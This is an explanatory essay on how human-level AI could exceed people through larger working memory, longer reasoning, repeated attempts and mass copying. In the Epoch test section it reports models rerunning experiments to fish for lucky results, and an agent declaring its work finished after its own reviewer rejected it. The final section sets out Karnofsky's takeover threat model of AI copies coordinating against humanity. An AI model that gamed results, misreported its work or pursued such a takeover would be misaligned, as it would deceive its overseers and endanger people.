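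Psychologists still disagree about whether working memory has a single limit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of about eight for digits and six for words, but only one or two for pictures of shaded cubes. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit is on our ability to maintain temporary links between items. As the lists in his experiments grew longer, people increasingly confused the words on the list with one another but rarely chose a word that wasn't on it, so they remembered the words but lost track of where each one belonged. If he is right, a mind with more working memory would maintain these links more reliably, which matters more for reasoning than remembering a longer list.

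### How many variables people can relate

Understanding how the items in a list depend on each other is a different ability from repeating the list. Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested this understanding in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave 30 academics and graduate students bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics, along with incomplete sentences to match to the graphs. All the participants had experience with this type of data.

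One topic was people's preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones. With two variables, the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. With three, that difference between flavours might be larger for iced cakes than for plain ones. With four, icing might increase that difference more for rich cakes than for low-fat ones. Two variables require 4 bars, and each added variable doubles the number, reaching 32 with five variables.

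People normally deal with complicated problems by splitting them up or grouping their parts. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and eggs together as one step. That doesn't work on the problems Halford's team used, because no subset of the variables gives the answer. To check that larger problems weren't harder only because there was more to read, the team compared one four-variable problem with two three-variable problems that had the same total number of bars and about as much text.

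Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three variables to four. With five, the participants did no better than chance. One of them said, "I kept losing information". The team concluded that people can relate at most about four variables at once.

Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, repeated the comparison with 86 students. The graphs and text stayed on the screen until the students answered, so nobody had to memorize them. Even so, the number who got both of their test problems right fell from 63 with three-variable problems to 50 with four-variable problems, and the average time rose from 52 seconds to 65. Scores on the four-variable problems were still far above chance, since guessing among four options would get both right only 6% of the time. Du and Sun did not test five variables.

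*Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* says that most two-year-olds can relate two variables, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. An AI that could relate five would be as far ahead of adults on this measure as adults are ahead of five-year-olds. But much of the overall difference between adults and five-year-olds must come from adults' decades of additional knowledge, so the comparison probably exaggerates what one more variable would add.

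### Working memory and intelligence

People with more working memory tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Relational knowledge*, say that working memory accounts for about 50% of the variation in fluid intelligence, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. So someone one standard deviation (SD) above the mean in working memory would, on average, be about 0.7 SD above the mean in fluid intelligence, or nearly 11 IQ points.

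Giving someone an extra SD of working memory wouldn't necessarily raise their IQ by 11 points. Cars with larger fuel tanks tend to have more powerful engines, but fitting a larger tank doesn't add power. Some third factor, such as the ability to concentrate and ignore distractions, might improve both working memory and IQ scores. The correlation also comes from people whose capacities differ by an item or two, so we can't use it to predict the effect of holding a thousand items in mind.

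Many researchers have tried to increase people's working memory through training to see what effect it has. In a common exercise called n-back, people are given a series of items and judge whether each one matches the item a fixed number of places earlier. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au, Sheehan and colleagues, 2015) combined 20 studies of n-back training and found a gain in fluid intelligence of about 0.24 SD, or three to four IQ points.

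A larger analysis by Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), covering 145 comparisons from 87 publications, was much less encouraging. Training improved performance on other working-memory tests, at least in the short term. But when the control group had also done some kind of training, there was no convincing evidence of improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic. Studies with larger gains in working memory did not show larger gains elsewhere. The larger analysis seems more reliable, because people who know they have had no training may try less hard on the second test.

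This is evidence against training, but weaker evidence against the value of a larger working memory. The exercises may have only taught people tricks for the tests, without increasing their capacity.

### Chunks, paper and notation

Tricks can greatly increase the number of digits a person can recall. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a man known as SF who raised his digit span from an ordinary seven to 82 over two years of practice. A second man, DD, learned SF's system and reached 68. Both were runners, and they stored groups of digits as running times, so that 3526 might become 35 minutes and 26 seconds. They also memorised a structure that they used to recall the groups in order.

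SF's working memory had apparently not grown. In earlier tests, his span for letters stayed at about six, since he had no system for them. He had learned to quickly store digits in long-term memory and retrieve them. Chess masters have a similar skill. After seeing a position from a real game for 5 to 10 seconds, they can recall it almost perfectly, while beginners remember three or four pieces. When the pieces are placed randomly, masters do as badly as everyone else.

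If practice can multiply a person's effective memory by more than ten, and paper can multiply it further, extra working memory may add little. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a similar argument about tools in general. Halford's task seems to support it. The academics failed with five variables, but anyone who knows the method can work out the direction of a five-variable interaction with a pencil, by adding up 16 of the 32 bars and subtracting the other 16. Mathematicians also work with five-dimensional spaces all the time, although Halford said in *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland press release, that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. They can't picture these spaces, but the algebra is hardly more difficult than in three dimensions.

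So the limit is much less strict than it seems, but these methods all have drawbacks. The first is that they take time to learn. SF needed 264 practice sessions to get to 82 digits, and the skill was useless for anything else. Miller describes a quicker method, in which people learned to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5. After studying for five or ten minutes, everyone could recall more binary digits than before, though fewer than expected from how many of the new names they could remember.

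The second cost is that a chunk hides its contents. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads it off a dial has one number to think about instead of three. That is enough to obey a speed limit, but the number doesn't show how speed would change if the same journey took twice as long. To work that out, the driver has to unpack the chunk and hold all three variables in mind again.

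The third is that someone must already know which calculation to do. The pencil method works for cakes because statisticians worked out long ago how to define an interaction. A scientist who doesn't yet know which five variables matter can't add up the right bars.

### What notes cannot replace

Writing facts down preserves them, but the reader still has to notice how they are related. Boger and Franconeri, in *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, showed how easily people miss such relationships. They gave people 15 seconds to study simple bar graphs and asked them to look for interesting patterns. One graph had four bars showing the heights of two children at ages 10 and 12, and one of the children had shrunk. 44% of viewers missed this when that child's two bars were far apart, but no one did when they were side by side. In another graph, a phone's battery lasted longer on video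 calls than on audio calls, and 58% missed this in the harder layout, compared with 32% in the easier one.

Four bars can be paired in six ways, so checking them all takes only a few seconds. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. A researcher with 1,000 notes has 499,500 pairs, any of which might contain a discovery. Someone who can consider four notes together sees six pairs at a time, and would need at least 83,250 looks to see every pair. At ten seconds a look, that would take nearly six working weeks. With five notes at a time, it would take about three and a half weeks.

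The advantage is larger for relationships that involve more than two facts. The table shows how many combinations a mind can consider in one look.

| Facts that must come together | Four items in mind | Five items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 166 million |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 41 billion |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 trillion |

A mind that can hold five items at once instead of four can consider 1.7 times as many pairs, 2.5 times as many groups of three and 5 times as many groups of four. It can also consider five facts together without chunking them.

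Researchers know which facts in their notes are likely to matter, and a computer can check every pair once someone has told it what to look for. The hard cases are those where no one has thought to look. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others described poor blood flow in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that makes fingers cold and numb. Neither group of papers cited the other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A mind that could hold both sets of papers at once would have been much more likely to see the connection. But Swanson had an ordinary human memory and a library, so the discovery was within human reach, though people had been slow to make it.

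### How limits shape human thought

Having little working memory might even be useful, if it forces people to find simple explanations. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that much of what we think of as intelligence is a response to three limits. People have limited time to learn, so they learn from a few examples. Each brain has limited computation, so they break problems into parts. They can't copy what they know directly into another brain, so they use language and teaching.

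Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube as one example. Researchers have used computers to show that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side, and their method fits in a booklet. He argues that a machine with enough computation doesn't need subgoals, and that this is why Go experts find some of AI systems' moves alien.

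Griffiths writes about computation in general, but the argument applies to working memory too. It suggests that an AI with far more working memory might reach correct answers that it couldn't explain briefly to a person. It doesn't show that the AI would think worse, since a mind with room for a thousand items can still use a short explanation when there is one. Even a mind with room for thousands of items would still need subgoals for most problems. The cube, for example, has about 43 quintillion positions, so a mind that could hold 10,000 of them would still need the booklet.

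### What language models hold in context

By 2026, several leading language models could accept a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. This resembles an enormous working memory, but a model that can accept that much text may not be able to relate its parts to one another.

A model turns each token into lists of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares a list for the current position (the "query") with a list for every earlier token (the "keys"). Each comparison gives a score, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

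weight of token i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The model then takes a weighted average of the information stored for each token. This operation is called attention, and the model repeats it many times in each layer.

The formula suggests why long texts cause trouble. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than all the others, which score the same. It gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only about 2% among a million, where irrelevant text makes up the rest of the average. Real models can reduce this problem in many ways, including with larger differences in score, but they have to learn to do so.

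In early tests, models had to find one odd sentence hidden in a long text. They soon did this almost perfectly, partly because the question used the same words as the sentence. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this clue in a test called *NoLiMa*. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character had been to Dresden. The model must connect the two by knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. Most of the models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

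Models do even worse when they must combine many facts from different places. *Oolong*, a 2025 test by Bertsch and colleagues, requires a model to classify and count entries throughout a text. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, which is less than their context windows can hold.

Such results go out of date quickly. In another test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the million-token version of this test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released months earlier, scored 18.5%. The models of late 2026 probably do better.

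Models can also use the equivalent of notes. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab kept a long text outside the context window and let a model write programs to search it and pass pieces to further copies of the model. This greatly improved results on questions about pairs of entries, which GPT-5 could hardly answer by reading the text directly. But the questions specified which pairs to look for, so this is closer to the pencil method than to Swanson's discovery.

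A context window holds far more than human working memory, but the models in one study seemed much less able than people to keep in mind anything that wasn't written there. A person can think of a number and remember it without writing it down. In *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models to do the same, then asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with a fresh run for each question. If a model had chosen a number, its chances of answering yes should add up to 100% across all the possible numbers. For most of the 17 models, they didn't. Those models apparently had no number in mind and made up an answer when asked. A model that can write private notes while it reasons could easily get round this, but it would then be relying on its text rather than on a hidden memory.

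### One more item, or thousands

An AI that matched a human expert in everything else but could hold one more item in mind would probably seem like a clever colleague. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the normal range for young adults at three to five meaningful items, so some people can already hold one more than average. The AI would make fewer slips in mental arithmetic and reread less. It might have a real advantage when there is no time for notes. Halford warned in the press release that people with too many variables to consider may simplify the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure. An air traffic controller who could relate five variables would sometimes avoid such a mistake. For a scientist with a month to think and plenty of paper, the extra item would mostly save time.

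An AI that could hold thousands of items in mind would have an advantage over people, provided it could relate them as reliably as a person relates four. A programmer with this ability could change one part of a large program and see at once what else would break. A lawyer could notice that a clause on page 3 of a contract conflicts with a definition on page 90 and an exception on page 212. A medical expert could compare thousands of findings from fields that never cite each other. People do all of these things now, but slowly, and they miss a lot. There may also be connections that depend on so many facts at once that no person would ever find them.

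Even then, most of the trillions of possible combinations would be worthless, and the AI would need good judgement to pick out the few that matter. A median adult with thousands of items in mind would see far more connections in a medical library than anyone can now, but might not know which were worth a clinical trial.

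## Trying harder: longer thought and more attempts

People often fail at problems they could have solved with more effort. They lose concentration, accept the first plausible answer or give up after one attempt. An AI with the speed, memory and judgement of a person could do better by trying harder. It could stay focused, think longer about each problem, or make many attempts and choose the best one.

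### Every hour as good as the best

Suppose that on an ordinary day a researcher has two excellent hours, four that are half as productive and two that are a quarter as productive, worth 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 excellent hours in total. If her attention stayed perfectly steady and all eight hours were excellent, she would be about 1.8 times as productive, which is about the same gain as thinking twice as fast. These numbers are invented, and the real gain may be smaller, because a good hour sometimes depends on the idle one before it.

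Steady attention helps more with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the result. Someone who makes a mistake in 1% of steps completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100). With an error rate of 0.1%, that rises to 90%. People can catch many of their mistakes by checking, so steadiness matters most when mistakes are hard to notice.

### What effort does for people

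Psychologists have paid people to do well on IQ tests to see how much effort matters. In 2011, Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined experiments on about 2,000 people and found that rewards raised scores by 0.64 SD on average, or nearly 10 IQ points. The gain was much larger among people who started with below-average scores. But some of the data came from Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who later pleaded guilty to fraud in other research. In 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported three experiments with 1,201 adults, in which payment raised scores by only about 0.17 SD, or 2.5 points. In each experiment, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

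So most adults apparently try fairly hard on an IQ test without being paid. But each puzzle takes only a minute or two, so the result doesn't show how much a month of thought would help with a harder problem.

Shane Frederick's cognitive reflection test, introduced in 2005, is a better example of people stopping too soon. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but a third of Frederick's 3,428 participants got all three of the test's questions wrong.

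Thinking longer wouldn't necessarily have helped these people, because a person can use the extra time to defend the original mistake. A 2019 analysis of 118 studies found that paying people didn't improve their scores. Andrew Meyer and Frederick later tried many ways to make people reconsider the bat-and-ball question, in 59 studies with over 72,000 participants. Many people kept their first answer even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

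Effort over many years is harder to study, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a decade of piano practice. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies of deliberate practice, structured training aimed at improving performance. In their corrected analysis, differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance at games such as chess, slightly less in music, a fifth in sport, and 5% or less in education and the professions. Anders Ericsson, who developed the theory of deliberate practice, objected that many of the studies had counted other kinds of practice.

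These percentages describe differences between people, not how much practice helps any one person. Everyone needs thousands of hours of practice to become a chess master, but Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that the total ranged from about 3,000 to about 23,600 hours. Some people can therefore make up for less talent by practising eight times as long, though others practise that much and never become masters.

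### How AI models think for longer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can't do much work on a hard question if it has to answer in one word. If it writes out its reasoning first, each step can build on the results of earlier ones. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses on a given problem, and longer reasoning is one way to increase it.

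Developers teach models to reason at length through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a cruder method. Whenever a model is about to stop reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait" instead, and the model carries on. This alone improved a small model's results on difficult problems.

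Another way to use more test-time compute is to run many attempts in parallel. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes choosing among finished attempts from scoring unfinished ones and continuing with the most promising. The software can choose among finished attempts by testing each one, asking another model to judge them, or taking the most common answer.

Extra thought helps with some questions more than others. *GIM* (2026), a test of many kinds of thinking, compared the same models at different thinking-time settings. Moving from the medium to the high setting improved logical reasoning about twice as much as world knowledge. This makes sense, because someone who has never learned the capital of Mongolia can't work it out. GPT-5.4 Pro, already one of the best models on the test, gained almost nothing from its highest setting.

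Long reasoning can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small models on 60 contest mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then fell. Much stronger models now benefit from hundreds of millions of tokens on some tasks, so the amount of reasoning that helps depends on the model as well as the problem.

### Why each step takes ten times the effort

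*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule for how a model's accuracy depends on the amount it writes while thinking:

accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

With logarithms to base 10, each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount, a. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second step takes ten times as many extra tokens. If human thought followed this rule, someone who had spent 20 years on a problem would gain only as much from another 20 years as someone who had spent an hour on it would gain from a second hour.

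This pattern arises partly because the problems in a test vary widely in difficulty. For example, a test might have equal numbers of four kinds of problem, which a model has a 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 chance of solving in a single attempt. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Attempts at each problem | Average share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
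| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

After the first row, each tenfold increase in effort adds roughly 25 percentage points, dropping slightly by the end, because it brings one more kind of problem within reach. The rule describes an average over many problems. On a single problem, extra effort may achieve nothing for a long time and then suddenly succeed. The rule must also fail eventually, because scores can't exceed 100%.

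The philosopher Toby Ord compared longer reasoning with more reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On contest mathematics, using 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. But 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. He concluded in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had helped mainly by letting models reason for longer, and that the gains that took relatively little compute were nearly exhausted. This matters because a company pays for training once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

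Only some newer models still follow the logarithmic pattern. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The starting solution scores 0%, and an estimate of the best attainable result scores 100%. The paper also tested six models with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time. For two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, each doubling of the time added about 5 points, or about 17 for each tenfold increase. For two Claude models, the gain from each doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest, so their returns were better than logarithmic.

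More time did not make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, scored 12.4% with the full time, while Sol scored 14.7% with 1/32 of it, at about the same cost. Recent progress has not come only from more computation, either. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%, up from Fable 5.1's 29.1%, and each attempt cost only about 20% more. Prices are a rough guide to computation, but the newer model seems to use its effort better, which Ord could not have anticipated when comparing o1's training.

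### A hundred attempts at a 1% chance

If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 459. An AI that usually fails could therefore become quite reliable by trying repeatedly, which few people would have the patience to do.

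The attempts have to be independent, though. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 10% chance of solving one in every ten problems, and no chance of solving the other nine because they all require an idea it lacks. Its average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each problem it will have solved only about 10% of them, and more attempts won't help. Copies of one model are especially likely to share a blind spot because they have all learned the same things, whereas people working separately at least have different educations.

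When total time is fixed, making more attempts also leaves less time for each. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either one full-length run or two runs of half the length, and submitted whichever of the two did better on the test cases the agents could see. The single long run won by 5.7 points on average. It would still have won by 3.4 points if the shorter run with the higher final score had always been submitted. Building on earlier work raises scores on these tasks, and a new attempt has to start over.

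### Picking out the right answer

A success among many attempts is useful only if someone can recognise it. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is right, and a test passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Among 100 attempts, about one right answer and five wrong ones will pass, so an answer that passes is right only 17% of the time. Making 10,000 attempts doesn't raise that percentage, because about 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones will pass. If the test let through only 0.1% of wrong answers, an answer that passed would be right 91% of the time.

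Taking the most common answer doesn't solve this either, because a single mistake can easily come up more often than a right answer that appears 1% of the time. The method works when mistakes are scattered and the right answer comes up most often.

Mathematics has an exceptionally good test. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in the language of a program such as Lean, which checks every step. The check is quick and doesn't require anyone to understand the proof. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the 372 results that OpenAI had released the day before, although Lean had already certified some of them.

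Engineering tests are less complete. In OWE-Bench, using the visible test cases to choose among eight attempts captured only about half of the possible gain. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones. In another task, detecting faults in machine bearings, every attempt got a perfect score on the available data, so the scores couldn't show which would work on new machines.

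In other fields, the only reliable check is slow, as with clinical trials, or no reliable check exists. A government can't run its economy twice to compare two policies, and historians can't rerun the First World War to see what caused it. This also makes it harder to train models in these fields, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

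Extra time sometimes helps because it allows more checking. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), AI agents had to write training tasks of the right difficulty for another model. When the model Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.18 to 0.54. The extra time let it test its drafts on the other model and adjust them, since it could not tell how hard they were just by thinking about them.

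### A proof and a failed invention

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how differently large efforts can turn out. The first was a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made about quantum computers. They had asked whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of 0s and 1s after reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer.

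The quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies a lot, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it, however long the string is. If so, an ordinary computer could read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly mattered. It could then estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes, without reading exponentially more bits than the quantum computer.

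Researchers had worked on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture for well over a decade. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its research system on the problem, using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, which passed a check in the proof checker Lean, and it later improved the result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that some graduate students had built their whole research programmes around the problem, and that people would very likely have solved it given some more years. The theorem doesn't affect the best-known quantum speed-ups, such as the one for factoring large numbers, because those speed-ups depend on inputs with a special structure.

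The second result was a failure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which two models had to invent a new way to train language models. Epoch compared their inventions with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time (3,000 hours on specialised chips). GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training down. The model seems to have got there by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

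When the models ran out of ideas, they repeated nearly identical experiments and kept the best results. This can make luck look like improvement. If chance alone shifts scores by about 1 point (one standard deviation), the best of 10 runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than it really is, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points better. Fable 5 acknowledged this when it described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

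Much of the difference probably comes from how easily results can be checked. Lean can check every step of a proof conclusively with little compute, whereas each training experiment takes a lot of compute and gives a partly random result. But PSI also used a different model, and its proof built on ideas that mathematicians had already published. Aaronson doesn't know how much of the success was due to PSI's system and how much to the model. Failed attempts at a proof also don't make news, and Aaronson assumes that OpenAI had tried the same conjecture and failed.

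The models in Epoch's test lacked more than effort. Two newer models did not match the results of the human method, even though they had probably seen it during training. One of them, Fable 5.1, started to build it but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. That could be a failure of persistence or judgement, since a good researcher has to know when a disappointing result is a reason to stop.

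### Who gains more from extra time

In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on seven AI research problems in a test called RE-Bench. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick progress and then got stuck, while the experts kept improving.

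The best agents now keep improving for much longer. In *ResearchGym* (February 2026), agents' progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, as they lost track of what they had done. By November, the Claude models in OWE-Bench (Cole and colleagues) gained the most from the last doubling of their time, on tasks lasting up to 18 hours. But OWE-Bench compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would have gained more. Returns also varied by task. On two tasks, the second quarter of a full-length run added about 9 points and the last quarter about 2.

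Agents also have trouble using the time they are given. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which agents spent less than half of their budgets for calls to AI models. One agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed course again, although it had 110 hours left. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper.

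When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, it scored 14 points higher, even though 38 of its 48 runs with the longer deadline ended within four hours. It behaved as if it had planned its effort around the deadline. So some models could already achieve more by trying harder, without any new ability.

A better model can also make up for having less time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used one of two Claude models to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

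### Ten hours or five years on a one-hour problem

Ten times as much effort would make a human-level AI more dependable, but not very impressive. It would help most with problems that the AI can already solve some of the time. If the AI has a 10% chance per attempt and can recognise a right answer, ten independent attempts raise its chance to 65%. A 1% chance rises only to just under 10%. An employer would notice fewer careless mistakes and more thorough work, as from a conscientious colleague. An hour of thought would usually be enough for everyday questions.

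At 10,000 times the effort, the AI could spend about five working years on every problem that a person would give an hour. People put that much work into only a few problems, as Andrew Wiles did when he spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An AI that gave every contract, computer program and engineering drawing this much attention would find many mistakes that experts miss, and in mathematics it would probably solve problems that no one had been able to solve. This would be impressive even if its best ideas were no better than an expert's. The benefit would be much smaller in fields where no one can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

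A median adult given five years per question could train as a lawyer before answering a legal question, and might then answer it as well as many lawyers would. But five years wouldn't be enough for most adults to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The bat-and-ball studies suggest that some people would spend the time becoming more confident in a wrong answer.

Effort on this scale is still expensive. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of standard tests, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). At that price, 10,000 times the effort would cost about $265,000 per task. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work fell fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that much effort would fall to the current price of one ordinary task in just under seven years.

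## Many copies of a human-level mind

It takes about 30 years to raise and train each surgeon. A developer has to train a human-level AI only once, and can then copy it onto as many computers as the developer can afford. Every copy starts with all the skills of the original. In the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace suggests that cheap and perfect copying of people would transform the world even if nobody became any cleverer.

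Copies can also work day and night. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a copy running nonstop at human speed works as many hours as 4.2 employees. An employer can rent copies for only as long as they are needed, for example by starting a thousand on Monday and switching them off on Friday.

They may also be cheap. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* considers a debugging job that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 in pay. If GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, could do the job, using it would cost $1 to $10.

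### How many workers the chips could run

To estimate the number of workers, we need to know how much text the chips can produce and how much text a day's work requires.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, they could write about 6 billion tokens a second. This assumes the model reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, as an agent working on a medium-sized task might.

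Epoch's work on OpenAI measures a day's work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so it would need 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work. The estimate here uses 2.5 million, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and assumes that half the chips are free to run workers:

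6 billion tokens a second × ½ × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2.5 million tokens ≈ 104 million workers

The table shows how the result moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Central value | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per second | 6 billion | 0.5 billion (long documents): 9 million workers | 20 billion (short documents): 350 million workers |
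| Share of chips running workers | Half | A tenth: 21 million | All: 210 million |
| Tokens for a day's work | 2.5 million | 8 million: 32 million | 240,000: 1.1 billion |

The chips could run 540,000 workers if all three values are pessimistic, and 7.2 billion, or nearly one for every person alive, if all three are optimistic.

The calculation also assumes that a human-level AI would cost no more per token than Kimi K2.6 and would need no more tokens for a day's work than GPT-5 did. If the first human-level AI had to reason ten times as long to reach that level, the central estimate would fall to 10 million. Today's models are also not full replacements for employees. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its recent research, six models tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee.

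Other estimates are just as uncertain. Epoch estimated that OpenAI alone could run 7 million copies in 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that all the chips memory makers can supply between 2025 and 2027 could run top models for as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees work, or a cheaper model for as many hours as 8 billion work. The figures for top models correspond to 33 to 171 million copies running at once, the range given in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

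Errors of this size matter less than they seem to, because the capacity to run AI is growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. If the 4.6× rate continued, an estimate ten times too high would be correct a year and a half later.

These numbers would matter most if AI stopped improving at about human level. *Counting AGIs* calls this an "AI coldsnap" and suggests several possible causes, including a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips. If only a few copies could run, the world would hardly change, but a hundred million, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US full-time workforce of 135 million.

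### A hostile population and a country of geniuses

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that numbers alone could make human-level AI dangerous. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022), he asked what would happen if AIs with roughly human abilities worked together to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they might. He assumed that training the first such AI would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations per second. The amount of computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year.

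That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one, so their population might soon reach billions. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thought humanity would be in serious trouble even if none of the copies were cleverer than a person.

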